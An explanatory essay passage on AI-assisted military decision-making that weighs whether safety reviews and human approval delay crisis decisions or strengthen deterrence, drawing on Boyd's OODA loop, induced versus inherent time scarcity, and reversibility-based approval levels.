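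But delay can also prevent a mistaken war. A leader with an extra day might learn that the tankers were carrying milk, and Kennedy thought a week of discussion had led him to a more prudent choice. Careful checks can even strengthen deterrence if the adversary knows about them. With the unreliable warning software in the earlier example, the result was only 15 because q, the chance of being struck without having attacked, was 75%. If a review process lowered q to 10%, the result would rise to 70 even if p fell to 80%. The adversary would have slightly less reason to fear a response but much less reason to fear an unprovoked attack.

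These numbers are invented, and Osoba offers no historical case in which AI governance weakened deterrence. The scenario is still a good reason to ask when each check takes place. Safety reviews, training, red-team exercises and records of data sources happen mostly in peacetime, so they need not delay decisions in a crisis. Some would save time, because an analyst can look up where a data feed came from instead of telephoning the supplier. The dangerous delays come mainly from approvals that begin only after the warning arrives.

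Speed is also less of an advantage than it may seem. Many military arguments for AI draw on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decision-making as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) points out that Boyd did not think the advantage lay in speed alone. A government that goes through the loop quickly but misunderstands its adversary will reach the wrong decision sooner.

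*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time and argues that both erode human control over decision-support systems and put compliance with the law on going to war at risk. Scarcity is inherent when a missile is in flight, because little time is left whatever anyone does. It is induced when a leader demands an answer in ten minutes only because the software can produce one. In that case, the ministry can restore the lost time by changing its procedure.

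A ministry could also require longer checks for actions that are harder to reverse. Sending more patrols or moving aircraft to safer bases is easy to reverse, so it might need only one official's approval, although an adversary could still misread it. An attack on another country would need the full process. Even when time is unavoidably short, some decisions can usually take longer. A government could let a defensive system shoot down an incoming missile at once and still require a slow human decision before firing at the country that seemed to have launched it.
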